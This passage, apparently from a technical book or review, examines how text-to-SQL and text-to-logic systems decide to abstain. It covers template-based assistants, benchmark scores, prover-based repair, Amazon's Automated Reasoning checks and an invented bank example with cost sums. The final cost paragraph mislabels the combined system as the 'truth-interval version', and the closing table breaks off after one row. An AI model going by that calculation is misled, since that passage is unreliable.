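Zhelun Wu led the development of a data assistant at Apple between 2021 and 2024 and describes it in *Never the Number*. Users could type whatever they liked, unlike in the older, menu-based NLMenu, but the assistant answered only questions that fitted one of a few thousand templates. The users were sales staff who asked, for example, how many phones a store had sold last week. They couldn't read SQL, and they acted on whatever figure they got.

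The design lets software that can make things up influence which question the assistant answers, but never the value it returns. A language model therefore helps interpret requests and words the replies, while ordinary code chooses the query and the database calculates the number.

### From a message to a fixed query

A template is a question with gaps, such as "How many [model] does [city] have in stock?" Someone who knows the database writes it and records which table holds the answer, which column belongs to each gap, and whether to add up or count the values. The assistant then handles a message in five steps:

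1. It picks out the products, places, dates and measures that the message mentions.
2. If something is missing, it asks. A user who types only "sales" gets a request for more detail.
3. It looks for a template whose gaps these details fill.
4. It shows the user the completed question, such as "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?", and asks whether this is correct.
5. If the user agrees, fixed code turns the question into SQL and the database runs it.

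If no template fits, the assistant runs no query and suggests the nearest questions it can answer. Users therefore learn something about its limits when it refuses, whereas PRECISE's users often did not.

The assistant can also detect some requests that sound clear but have no single correct answer. Suppose a user asks for sales in premium-tier and standard stores, and some stores belong to both classes. Premium stores sold 600 phones and standard stores sold 900, but 250 of those sales appear in both figures. A program that writes its own SQL might add the two figures and return 1,500 when the stores sold 1,250, and the error would not be obvious. Wu's assistant asks the user to choose one class at a time.

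### Structural and statistical abstention

Wu classes the assistant's refusals as structural abstention. Statistical abstention, by contrast, first produces a candidate answer and then estimates whether to trust it.

The boundary is less sharp in the actual assistant, which chooses a template by combining the kinds of detail in the message with a score for how closely the wording resembles each template. That score therefore affects which question the user sees, though the assistant doesn't use a score to decide whether to trust a finished answer.

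Wu recommends structural abstention under three conditions:

- Users treat the output as fact and can't or won't check the query.
- The same kinds of question keep coming up.
- A wrong answer costs more than a refusal.

An analyst who explores unfamiliar patterns and reads SQL fluently meets none of these conditions, and Wu thinks a language model that writes queries freely suits that analyst better. If only the second condition is unmet, Wu suggests using templates where they fit and a language model for other questions.

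### Errors that can still get through

Wu's design guarantees that no language model produces a figure and that anyone can reconstruct the query from the confirmed question. Wu overstates another guarantee, that the remaining failures are visible refusals and not wrong facts, as Wu's own list of exceptions shows.

A badly written template fails silently. If the template for stock levels reads a table of deliveries, every user who asks about stock gets a wrong number under a correctly worded question. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the same query runs each time. (The advantage is that one correction fixes the error for everyone.)

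A request can match a valid template even when the assistant misreads it, for example by mistaking "Phone 12" for "Phone 11". The assistant can also fill in a missing city from the user's past questions, so someone who usually asks about Riverton may get Riverton's sales when they wanted the national total.

The confirmation step is the main protection against misreadings, but Wu concedes that users may agree carelessly. In one published example, the assistant skips the step. A user types "phone sales in Riverton" and immediately gets a figure for a date they never mentioned. The reply states the date, so an attentive user could notice.

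Wu's disclosure rules exclude figures for accuracy and use, and the team never counted how many messages led to an answer, a follow-up question or a refusal. Two years in production show that a company can run such an assistant, but not that its answers were right. Wu also acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the central claim, that visible refusals are better than wrong answers users don't notice. A test would give the same questions to both kinds of system and count how many errors users catch.

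### Why a tool-using pipeline replaced the templates

The team tried two alternatives. The first was a language model trained on tens of thousands of questions and queries, many of them from the template system. It handled common questions reasonably well but gave no sign of which answers were wrong, so the team never deployed it.

The second pipeline gave a general language model tools for looking up dates and store names, and the model wrote the SQL. It handled date formats that the rules missed, worked better across several languages and recorded its lookups. It was also slower, and it could produce different queries for the same question. Faster software made the delay acceptable, and the team began moving to this pipeline in the project's final phase.

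Wu argues that the change supports the original design, because the database still did the arithmetic and the record allowed some checking. But the language model now wrote the query, and a wrong filter gives a wrong total even when the arithmetic is correct. Wu's own comparison lists a fluent wrong answer as the expected failure of both alternatives. The new pipeline therefore gained broader coverage but lost the main benefit of structural refusal. Wu would now keep the templates and use a tool-using model only for requests that match none of them.

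### A score that penalises wrong answers

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for statistical abstention. It uses equal numbers of questions that a database can and can't answer. Questions are unanswerable because a column is missing, SQL can't do the task or the answer requires outside knowledge. A system scores 1 for a correct query or for refusing an unanswerable question, and 0 for refusing an answerable one. It loses c points for a wrong query or any query written for an unanswerable question. The final score is the average, as a percentage.

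As in the exam scoring described earlier, the penalty sets a threshold. With c = 10, answering an answerable question raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A system that refuses every question scores 50.

The table shows results for 1,868 questions about hospital records. Comparing the scores at different penalties gives the number of wrong answers, which we can use to calculate coverage and selective risk.

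| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse everything | 0% | undefined | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o checking the question and the query | 9% | 12% | 46.7 |
| GPT-3.5, answering only if five samples agree | 28% | 10% | 45.0 |
| T5, with a threshold on its least certain token | 44% | 11% | 36.6 |

Each system got more than 9% of its answers wrong, so answering lowered its score on average. Across the benchmark's four question collections, no method beat refusing everything by more than 1.4 points. The method that reached that margin, on questions about flights, answered only 46 of 952 questions and got 3 wrong. Without refusals, the same model got 81.5% of the answerable flight questions right, so its checks rejected most of its correct answers.

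The penalty also gives a way to apply Wu's third condition. Suppose a template system answers 40 of 100 answerable questions and gets 0.5% of those answers wrong, while a language model answers 90 and gets 5% wrong. Their totals are 39.8 − 0.2c and 85.5 − 4.5c, so the template system does better once c exceeds about 10.6. Nobody can do this calculation for the real assistant without Wu's coverage and error rate.

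### The EHRSQL 2024 shared task

Systems built for one database did much better in a competition that used the same score. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports on eight teams that were given 1,167 questions about hospital records, 233 of them unanswerable. The table gives the top five. Coverage and selective risk are again calculated from the scores, and their exact values depend slightly on which questions the systems got wrong.

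| Team | Main way of refusing | Wrong outputs | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LG AI Research & KAIST | Model trained to refuse | 8 | about 69% | 1.0% | 81.3 |
| PromptMind | Three models must agree | 9 | about 64% | 1.2% | 74.9 |
| ProbGate | Threshold on token probabilities | 9 | about 63% | 1.2% | 74.2 |
| KU-DMIS | Several samples must agree | 15 | about 54% | 2.4% | 59.2 |
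| AIRI NLP | Question classifier, then a check that the query runs | 29 | about 53% | 4.7% | 44.0 |

A system that refused every question would have scored 20. The winner made 8 errors in roughly 800 answers, so its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence.

This is the best result for statistical abstention on the task, but the conditions were favourable. The organisers warn that one effective technique, training on a model's own labels for the test questions, may not work in live use. The questions were also repetitive, since all the answerable ones came from 134 templates, and 100 of those also appeared in the training data. Wu's second condition describes this kind of repetition, so the competition would have been a good test for a template system, but the overview doesn't list a system that refused every question that matched no template.

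### Unfamiliar databases and longer queries

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested what happens when the questions or databases change. They measured the entropy of each token in a query and used the highest value as the query's uncertainty. A second model then sorted queries into probably right and probably wrong.

The results below are for T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They are ranges because the paper treats its rate of needless refusals as a share of all refusals in one place and as a share of all questions in another.

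| Test questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital questions on a familiar database | 65–71% | 3–4% |
| Databases absent from training | 32–57% | 9–17% |
| Longer queries than in training | 22–26% | 40–49% |

The system caught 85% of the errors on the longer queries, but T5-3B got only 28% of these questions right to begin with, so the errors the system missed still made up a large share of the answers. Somov and Tutubalina also found that the method was better at spotting questions the database couldn't answer than at spotting wrong queries for questions it could answer.

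Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, apply refusal to an earlier step, in which a model chooses the tables and columns for the query. The model's token probabilities were close to 1 whether its choices were right or wrong, so a threshold on them would have been useless. They trained probes on the model's internal activity to detect the token where it goes wrong, and used conformal prediction to set how readily the system stops.

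On BIRD, a collection of difficult questions about realistic databases, the system chose tables for 68.1% of questions and was right for 98.9% of those. Without refusals, it was right 79.7% of the time. It refused 12.8% of questions needlessly. But choosing the right tables doesn't ensure a correct query. Even when given exactly the right tables and columns, a model with 7 billion parameters got about a third of the BIRD queries wrong.

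A second model can check the finished query. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared several signals of whether a query is correct, using 800 BIRD questions, of which GPT-4o-mini had answered 45% correctly. Agreement among eight sampled queries reached an AUROC of 0.675 at best, because the samples often agreed on the same wrong query. The combined judgements of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.82. With all the signals together, the system could answer 27% of questions with a selective risk of 24%, meaning that 24% of those answers were wrong, which is far too high for users who take every figure as fact.

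### How researchers decide that a query is right

Most of these studies count a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. A query with a different meaning can pass this test by coincidence. For example, "more than 10 sales" and "at least 10 sales" return the same list of stores if no store had exactly 10 sales.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested a conformal guarantee that at most 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, where refusals don't count as wrong. Two SQL experts judged the answers and found that two models had answered 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions wrongly. A stricter test, which runs each query on several databases, was also unreliable: the experts judged that only 36% to 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong, as were 15% to 18% of those it accepted.

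The error rates from the hospital competition may therefore be too low. Its database covers only 100 patients, which makes coincidental matches more likely.

### Valid SQL can still answer the wrong question

Constrained decoding can resemble structural refusal because it also uses a grammar and a parser. A language model writes SQL one token at a time, and a program called PICARD checks the most probable next tokens and discards those that can't lead to valid SQL. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) gives two examples of what PICARD filters out, an empty "count()" and a table name that isn't in the database. According to *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023), PICARD eliminates almost all invalid queries.

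But PICARD rejects parts of an answer rather than the question itself. It keeps looking for a valid query, and can usually find one because SQL is so flexible. For example, TrustSQL includes an unanswerable question about the average attendance capacity of all shows. The database records attendance but not capacity. A language model wrote a query for average attendance, which returned 1,326.4. Every part of that query is valid, so a constrained decoder would accept it.

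The constraint can even cause such an error. Suppose a model starts to write "attendance_capacity", a column that doesn't exist. Without a constraint, the database would report an error and the user would know something was wrong. A constrained decoder would allow "attendance", block "_capacity" and complete a query that runs. Adding "no answer" to the grammar would make refusal possible, but whether the model refused would still depend on its probabilities, so the refusal would be statistical.

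Checking that the query runs and returns rows adds little. In Richardson's test, this check predicted correctness no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50.

Wu's assistant could make the same mistake if it read "attendance capacity" as "attendance", but its user would see the words "average attendance" before getting a number.

### Flawed questions and current models

Recent language models also tend to write a query when they should object. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions they were derived from. One flawed question asks about the "person with id 5" in a database that doesn't make clear who counts as a person. A model may treat this as an actor's id without saying so.

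The models answered questions under three conditions: with no warning, with a warning that the question might contain errors, and with a statement that it did contain an error. That statement was false for the sound questions. The table shows how often four of the models noticed a flaw and how often they still wrote SQL for a sound question.

| Model | No warning: flaws noticed | Possible error: flaws noticed | Possible error: sound questions given SQL | Stated error: flaws noticed | Stated error: sound questions given SQL |
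| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 73.7% | 96.8% | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did best without a warning but still missed more than half of the flaws. The mild warning helped the models catch many more flaws and had little effect on how the first three handled sound questions. The stronger statement made Qwen3.5-397B refuse almost everything, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell flawed questions from sound ones.

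Other developers put the decision to refuse in a separate component. *LatentRefusal* (2026) uses a probe on the model's internal activity to decide whether the system should write any SQL. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses two checks at different points in an agent's work, one for unanswerable questions and another for errors in the SQL. Both methods rely on an estimate, not on the form of the request.

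## Translating text into logic and refusing when no proof is found

Like valid SQL, valid logic written by a language model can answer the wrong question. In a text-to-logic pipeline, the model translates premises and a claim into formal statements. A theorem prover, a program that searches for derivations, then checks whether the claim follows from the premises. Refusing when the prover finds no proof resembles structural refusal, because the prover doesn't estimate confidence. However, a proof can be missing for several reasons, and many systems report all of them as "uncertain".

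### From three sentences to a verdict

Suppose the premises are "Every nurse has a vaccine" and "Mia is a nurse", and the claim is "Mia has a vaccine". A correct translation is:

- For every x, if Nurse(x) then Vaccinated(x)
- Nurse(mia)
- Claim: Vaccinated(mia)

The prover first tries to derive the claim. If it succeeds, the label is "true". Otherwise it tries to derive the negation, and if that succeeds, the label is "false". If both attempts fail, the usual label is "uncertain". Here the prover derives Vaccinated(mia) in one step, so the label is "true".

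Now suppose the model translates the second sentence as WorksAsNurse(mia). A person sees that the two predicate names mean the same thing, but the prover treats them as unrelated symbols. It can't prove the claim or its negation, so the system returns "uncertain" even though the original sentences settle the question.

Three outcomes are easy to confuse:

- **The translation doesn't parse.** It may lack a bracket, or use a predicate with one argument in one place and two in another. The prover never starts, so the result shows nothing about the claim.
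- **The prover finds no proof.** It may run out of time, or the translation may lack a link, as with WorksAsNurse. No program can determine for every set of first-order statements whether a proof exists, so a failed search doesn't always mean that there is none.
- **The premises leave the claim open.** If the second sentence were "Mia works at a hospital", she might or might not have a vaccine.

"Uncertain" is an answer only in the last case. In the other two, the system has failed to reach an answer and should try again or refuse. A program can sometimes show that the premises leave a claim open by finding two situations that fit them, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. But it would also find two such situations for the faulty translation with WorksAsNurse, because it checks only the formulas. Its result applies to the original sentences only if the translation is faithful.

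A bad translation can also produce too many proofs. Take the premises "Guests who order either soup or salad get free bread", "Leo ordered both" and "Leo got no free bread". If the restaurant means one dish but not both, these are consistent. But if the model translates "either … or" to include both, the first two premises imply that Leo got free bread, which contradicts the third. In classical logic, anything can be proved from a contradiction, as in the earlier example of Valium and the cheese moon. The prover can prove that Leo paid by card, which the premises never mention, and also that he didn't. If the system tries to prove a claim before trying to disprove it, and stops at the first proof, it answers "true".

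### Models that stop early

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, used a prover to help when a language model abstains. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The problems came from FOLIO (182 expert-written problems), ProofWriter (225 generated problems that need one to five steps), ProverQA (210 problems that need six to nine steps) and PrOntoQA (200 problems where every claim is true or false).

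The pipeline has three stages:

1. The model writes a proof as a list of steps, each with the premises or earlier steps that support it, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
2. The pipeline translates each step separately and keeps those that the prover can derive from their stated support.
3. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the claim, then its negation, from the premises and the remaining steps. The pipeline never changes a verdict of "true" or "false".

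The table covers only problems whose premises prove or disprove the claim, so every "uncertain" is a needless abstention. The first three columns of figures describe the language model alone, and the last two show the share of its abstentions that the prover then resolved correctly or wrongly.

| Dataset | Right | Abstained | Opposite label | Repaired correctly | Repaired wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
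| FOLIO | 77.1% | 19.7% | 3.1% | 48.7% | 3.5% |
| ProofWriter | 81.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 77.1% | 0.0% |
| ProverQA | 51.1% | 47.4% | 1.4% | 48.2% | 8.7% |

The models rarely proved the wrong side and mostly failed by stopping too soon. On ProverQA, proofs that ended in a needless abstention averaged 4.9 steps, compared with 8.7 for successful proofs, and most of the abandoned proofs contained no invalid step. In one ProofWriter problem, Grok 4.3 correctly derived that Bob is smart, then stopped four steps short of proving that Bob is not green.

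Repair raised average accuracy from 82.3% to 88.4% on FOLIO, from 87.4% to 96.8% on ProofWriter and from 65.0% to 78.8% on ProverQA. PrOntoQA was too easy to show a difference. Most of the gain came from running the prover on the original premises. Across the four collections, accuracy averaged 83.6% before repair, 90.3% when the prover used only those premises, and 91.0% when it also used the checked steps.

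In the accuracy calculation, "uncertain" is a label like any other. If it counts as a refusal instead, the published precision and recall figures imply that repair raised coverage on ProverQA from 38% to 57%, but also raised selective risk from 9% to 13%. On FOLIO, coverage rose from 55% to 61% and selective risk stayed at about 9%.

### Proofs from contradictory translations

The prover changed 378 verdicts, 326 of them correctly. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 came from contradictory formalizations. Because the prover tries to prove the claim before its negation, all 41 verdicts became "true". Another 28 changes came from contradictory formalizations but were correct only by chance. In 17 of these 69 cases, the model had misread an exclusive "either … or", as in the soup example.

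A program can check for contradictions before it accepts a proof. Canoğlu and Qara calculate that this would raise the share of correct changes on ProverQA from 78.4% to 96.4%, but lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points. The check would remove 39 wrong answers and 27 that were right by luck, which is worthwhile if you consider an error worse than a refusal.

The prover also failed to repair many abstentions, sometimes for the same reason as in the nurse example. One ProverQA problem about an animal named Forest includes a rule about adaptable snakes but never states that Forest is a snake. A translation also used a separate predicate, CarnivorousSnake, without linking it to "carnivorous". The proof works only if someone adds both links.

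Canoğlu and Qara also tested a simpler system that translates the whole problem at once. When it returned "uncertain", the premises left the claim open in 92% of cases on ProofWriter, but only 67% on FOLIO and 60% on ProverQA. It returns "true" or "false" only if it can prove exactly one side, so it also returns "uncertain" when a contradiction lets it prove both.

Confident mistakes remain in the three-stage pipeline because it never overrides them. In one case, the premises place Beijing in northern China, and the model concluded that the claim "Beijing is located in southern China" was false. The prover rejected this step because no premise states that the two regions are separate, but the pipeline kept the verdict. The prover had failed to confirm the final link to the verdict in 58 of 83 confident errors. A stricter system could refuse in such cases, but it would probably lose some correct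 answers too.

### How scoring hides refusals

LINC, a text-to-logic system from 2023, deals with parse errors by translating each problem several times. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) followed its procedure in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*. They asked a model for ten translations, ran each through a prover, discarded those that caused errors and took a majority vote among the rest. If all ten failed, they marked the problem wrong.

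The voting and scoring both hide refusal. If eight of the ten translations fail and the other two give "true", the vote is unanimous, just as it would be if all ten had given "true". If all ten fail, the system returns no answer, but this is scored the same as a confident wrong answer.

Counting refusals separately from wrong answers could change which system looks better. With the model Qwen2.5 7B, LINC got 54 of 81 problems right, while step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language got 71 right. Suppose the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a refusal, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule. The ten errors of step-by-step reasoning then add up to a penalty of 100. LINC's penalty is 270 if its 27 failures were all wrong answers, but only 27 if they were all refusals. LINC would be the better choice if at most eight were wrong answers, but we can't tell from its accuracy score how many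 were.

(LINC did have one clear advantage. When Bansal and colleagues swapped nouns for implausible ones without changing the logic, its accuracy moved by less than 5 points with every model, while that of direct answers fell by up to 41.)

Translation failures can be very common. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues ran older systems on questions about written policies. LINC failed to formalize 696 of 1,689 cases, and Logic-LM, a similar system, failed on 1,149.

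Some developers fill such gaps with the language model's own answer. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests, Logic-LM did this whenever its formalization failed, so its final accuracy covers both proved and unproved answers. Canoğlu and Qara therefore also report how often each system produced a usable formalization and how accurate it was in those cases.

### Checking facts before storing them

A correct proof from a false premise is still misleading. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each fact or rule a language model proposes before storing it for the solver.

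One check looks for support in the source text, and another restricts which predicates the model may enter as facts. In the nurse example, the model could enter Nurse(mia) but not Vaccinated(mia), so Vaccinated(mia) could only be derived from the rule. The system also translates each question twice and abstains if the results differ.

The checks depend on the task. For ContractNLI, which asks whether contracts support given statements, a language model rechecks the facts but may repeat an earlier misreading of the contract. For MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the system checks units and types, but a value with the right unit and type can still be wrong.

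Li and colleagues also tested a fallback in which the same language model answers the questions that the checked system leaves unanswered. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how often those extra answers were wrong.

| Task and model | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate of fallback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContractNLI, Seed | 93.0% | 12.4% | 50% |
| ContractNLI, DeepSeek | 79.9% | 11.3% | 38% |
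| MedCalc, Seed | 78.0% | 7.1% | 20% |
| MedCalc, DeepSeek | 66.6% | 4.8% | 19% |

The fallback raised accuracy over all MedCalc questions to about 90% with both models. But the answers it added were much less reliable than the checked ones, so users need to know which answers were checked. If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, the system should have left all four groups unanswered.

To isolate the effect of rechecking, Li and colleagues applied it to stored ContractNLI translations that had already passed the agreement test. With DeepSeek, it withheld 63 of 252 wrong answers and 51 correct ones. With Seed, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Ignoring the extra computation, rechecking is therefore worthwhile with DeepSeek if an error is more than 1.8 times as bad as a refusal, and with Seed if it is more than 2.75 times as bad.

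On 240 legal questions that require several steps, a solver with one translation and no checks got 98.8% right. The stricter policy refused seven questions and answered the other 233 correctly. So most of the accuracy came from the solver, and the checks removed the few remaining errors.

### Checking the translation against a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks the translation without a second language model. A large hand-written grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence, and the system certifies the language model's formula if a solver finds it equivalent to one of them. It rejects a formula only after comparing it with every reading it can handle. If it runs out of time or can't convert a construction into logic, it abstains rather than treating the failure as evidence of a bad translation.

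This resembles PRECISE, but with a much larger grammar. The system answers a problem only if it can certify every premise and the question, so one difficult sentence makes it decline the whole problem. It answered 25.5% of questions from ProofWriter, 70.2% from a similar collection, RuleTaker, and 56.7% from PrOntoQA, and all its answers were correct. On ProofWriter, using the first translation that compiled produced answers to about 90% of questions, but 15% of those answers were wrong.

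These collections use simple, repetitive English, and Clark and Katz adapted the conversion to the conventions of each one, so the perfect record may not hold for ordinary documents. The grammar can also allow readings that few speakers would intend. For example, it could certify "No guest paid" as a translation of "Some guest did not pay".

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon offers a text-to-logic system to companies that use chatbots to answer questions about their policies. A language model turns a policy document into rules, which staff can review. Several models then translate each question and answer into premises and claims, and a solver compares the translations before checking them against the rules. By default, all three translations must agree.

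AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven results, which separate the outcomes that other systems merge into "uncertain".

| Result | Meaning | Recommended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and rules | Show the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim may be true or false | Add the missing conditions, ask the user or add a caveat |
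| Impossible | The premises or rules conflict | Check the input, then the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Ask the user or improve the definitions |
| No translations | Some or all of the text doesn't fit the policy's vocabulary | Add the missing concepts or filter out the topic |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the system's limits | Shorten the input or simplify the policy |

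The result is "satisfiable" when a claim could be either true or false, and it comes with a scenario for each case. The solver checks for contradictions before it looks for a proof, so the result for the soup example would be "impossible", not "true". An and colleagues found a contradiction of this kind in an airline's refund policy. One rule denied refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers the airline had refused to board.

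The agreement threshold makes the policy partly statistical. Lowering it produces more verdicts but raises the risk of a wrong translation. A "valid" result covers only the parts of the text that the system translated. In AWS's example, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if the policy has no variable for fake notes. The system would probably list the phrase as untranslated, but the developer has to look for it.

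An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question–answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. About two thirds of the answers were valid. They report a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. A system that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. The system approved 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers.

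| Method | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's system, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.4% | 8.0% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| LINC | 6.6% | 1.3% |

With one translation, Amazon's system did no better than a language model that judged the answers directly. Requiring three translations to agree reduced the share of approvals that were wrong, but nearly halved the number of valid answers approved. Requiring three language-model judges to agree helped little, lowering the share of wrong approvals from 8.0% to 7.6%, but the three judges still approved more than twice as many valid answers as Amazon's system did. An advantage of Amazon's system is that it shows which rules support each verdict.

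A chatbot can also use the system's feedback to revise its answers. On policies from six companies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the system classed as valid from 9% to 46%. The same system provided the feedback and scored the results, so this is weak evidence that the revised answers were correct.

The first test used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours working on the rules, which raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. Wrong approvals fell from 2 of 13 approvals to 0 of 20, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

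## The three policies applied to the same requests

The systems in the previous sections handled photographs, database questions and logic puzzles, so their error rates are of little use for comparing the policies on the same task. This section applies all three policies to a few messages to an imaginary bank to make the differences easier to see.

The bank's program reads a customer's message and picks one of a dozen labels, such as "report a lost card", "freeze a card" or "send a bank statement". Each label starts an action. The program comes in three versions:

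- The threshold version has one network and answers if its largest softmax probability is at least 0.9.
- The interval version has five networks, whose outputs give a lower and an upper probability for what the customer wants. Rules then combine these with facts about the account. It answers if a label's lower bound is at least 0.9.
- The structural version has a grammar of request forms. It answers if every word has a place in a form, no gap in the form is empty and there is only one reading.

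| Message | Threshold | Interval | Structural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I lost my debit card yesterday" | 0.98, right answer | [0.95, 0.99], right answer | One reading, right answer |
| "How much is left on my credit card?" | 0.52, refuses | [0.48, 0.55], refuses | Two readings, refuses |
| "Can I freeze my mortgage rate?" | 0.93, wrong answer | [0.41, 0.96], refuses | No reading, refuses |
| "Cancel my payment to Anna" | 0.55, refuses | [0, 1], refuses | Empty gap, refuses |
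| "card 7 lost of pay pay not" | 0.91, wrong answer | [0.62, 0.95], refuses | No reading, refuses |
| "I need to make a statement about my stolen card" | 0.96, wrong answer | [0.94, 0.98], wrong answer | One reading, wrong answer |

The numbers are invented, and another network might well refuse the mortgage question or the garbled text. The comparison is meant to show the reason for each result.

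### What each version can tell the customer

"How much is left on my credit card?" can mean the debt still to pay or the credit still available, and nothing in the bank's records shows which one the customer means. All three versions refuse. The threshold version has only a low score, so it can report low confidence and perhaps list its two best guesses. The interval version has narrow bounds near 0.5 for both labels, which suggests ambiguity rather than a missing fact. The structural version can turn its two readings into a question about whether the customer wants to know how much they owe or how much they can still spend.

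For "Cancel my payment to Anna", the right label depends on whether the money has already left the account. If it hasn't, the bank can cancel the payment, and if it has, the bank must try to recall it. The threshold version refuses with the same vague message as before. In the interval version, the rules need the payment's status, which is unknown, so both labels get bounds of [0, 1]. The program can then look up the status. Without the rules, the five networks would probably all give each label about 0.5, because their training messages with this wording carried both labels. The request would then look ambiguous, with no sign that the payment's status was missing. The structural version finds an empty gap for the status and asks about it.

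A missing detail doesn't always justify a refusal, though. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a banking assistant that labels "pay people I owe" as a payment and passes it to another component, which asks for the details. Refusing to label the request would have been a mistake, because it was clearly a payment.

The mortgage question is outside the program's twelve labels but sounds like "Can I freeze my card?", so the threshold version picks "freeze a card". The interval version refuses because its networks happen to disagree about the phrase, and it can report that the request looks unfamiliar. The structural version can identify "mortgage rate" as the part that doesn't fit and list the things it can freeze.

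Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the topics a program covers, are common because customers don't know what those topics are. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset containing 150 kinds of request and others that are out of scope. The best system at the time recognised 66% of the out-of-scope requests. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a classifier with an explicit "out of scope" label recognised 891 of 1,000 such requests and wrongly gave that label to 96 of 4,500 requests that did fit. Out-of-scope requests from the program's own field may be harder to recognise. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) built a test for this by removing some banking topics from the list of known ones and using requests about them as the out-of-scope requests.

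The garbled text contains "card" and "lost", which is enough for the threshold version to report a lost card. The structural version finds no reading and can ask the customer to type the message again. It shouldn't call the message meaningless, because a narrow grammar would also reject "tsfr 200 to bank acc", which *Banking Done Right* gives as an example of a payment request.

*PassiveQA* (2026) shows how a system can explain its refusals reliably. Fixed code first determines the reason, such as an overly vague question or a missing required fact, and a language model then puts it into words.

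### The message that passes all three

The customer with the stolen card wants to describe the theft, as a witness would. But the grammar's lexicon lists "statement" only as a bank statement, and "about" as a way of naming the card that the statement covers. The grammar accepts "my stolen card" because people ask for statements for cards they no longer have. So there is exactly one complete reading, and the program sends a bank statement. The networks give the same answer, since nearly every training message containing "statement" was about bank statements.

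None of the three versions detects a problem to warn the customer about, although a human clerk would probably notice it at once. A separate safeguard, such as a confirmation question like the one in *Never the Number*, might catch it.

Labelled data can contain the same misreading. *Agentic Clustering* points out that CLINC150 labels three requests about a lost school report card, such as "my report card was lost help!", as reports of a lost bank card. A designer who used such data to set a threshold would count the misreading as a correct answer.

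### Costs per 100 requests

Suppose that a refusal costs 1 and a wrong answer costs c, and that the bank has measured its threshold and structural versions on typical requests (these figures are invented too). Out of every 100 requests:

- The threshold version answers 90 and gets 5% of those wrong. That makes 4.5 errors and 10 refusals, for a cost of 4.5c + 10.
- The structural version answers 60 and gets 0.5% of those wrong. That makes 0.3 errors and 40 refusals, for a cost of 0.3c + 40.

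The two cost the same when 4.5c + 10 = 0.3c + 40, so 4.2c = 30 and c is about 7.1. If an error costs more than that, the structural version is cheaper.

The bank could also pass the 40 structural refusals to a network with a threshold. Suppose this network answers 25 of them and gets 8% wrong, a higher error rate than the stand-alone network's because the grammar has already handled many of the easy requests. Its threshold must be stricter than the stand-alone network's, which answers 90 requests and so must answer at least 30 of these 40. The combination makes 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 errors and leaves 15 refusals, for a total penalty of 2.3c + 15.

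The truth-interval version has a lower total than the threshold version when 2.3c + 15 < 4.5c + 10, which means c > 5/2.2, or about 2.3. It has a lower total than the structural version when 2.3c + 15 < 0.3c + 40, which means c < 12.5. It therefore has the lowest total of the three when c is between about 2.3 and 12.5.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Structural | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
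| 1 | 14.5 | 40.3 | 17.3 |
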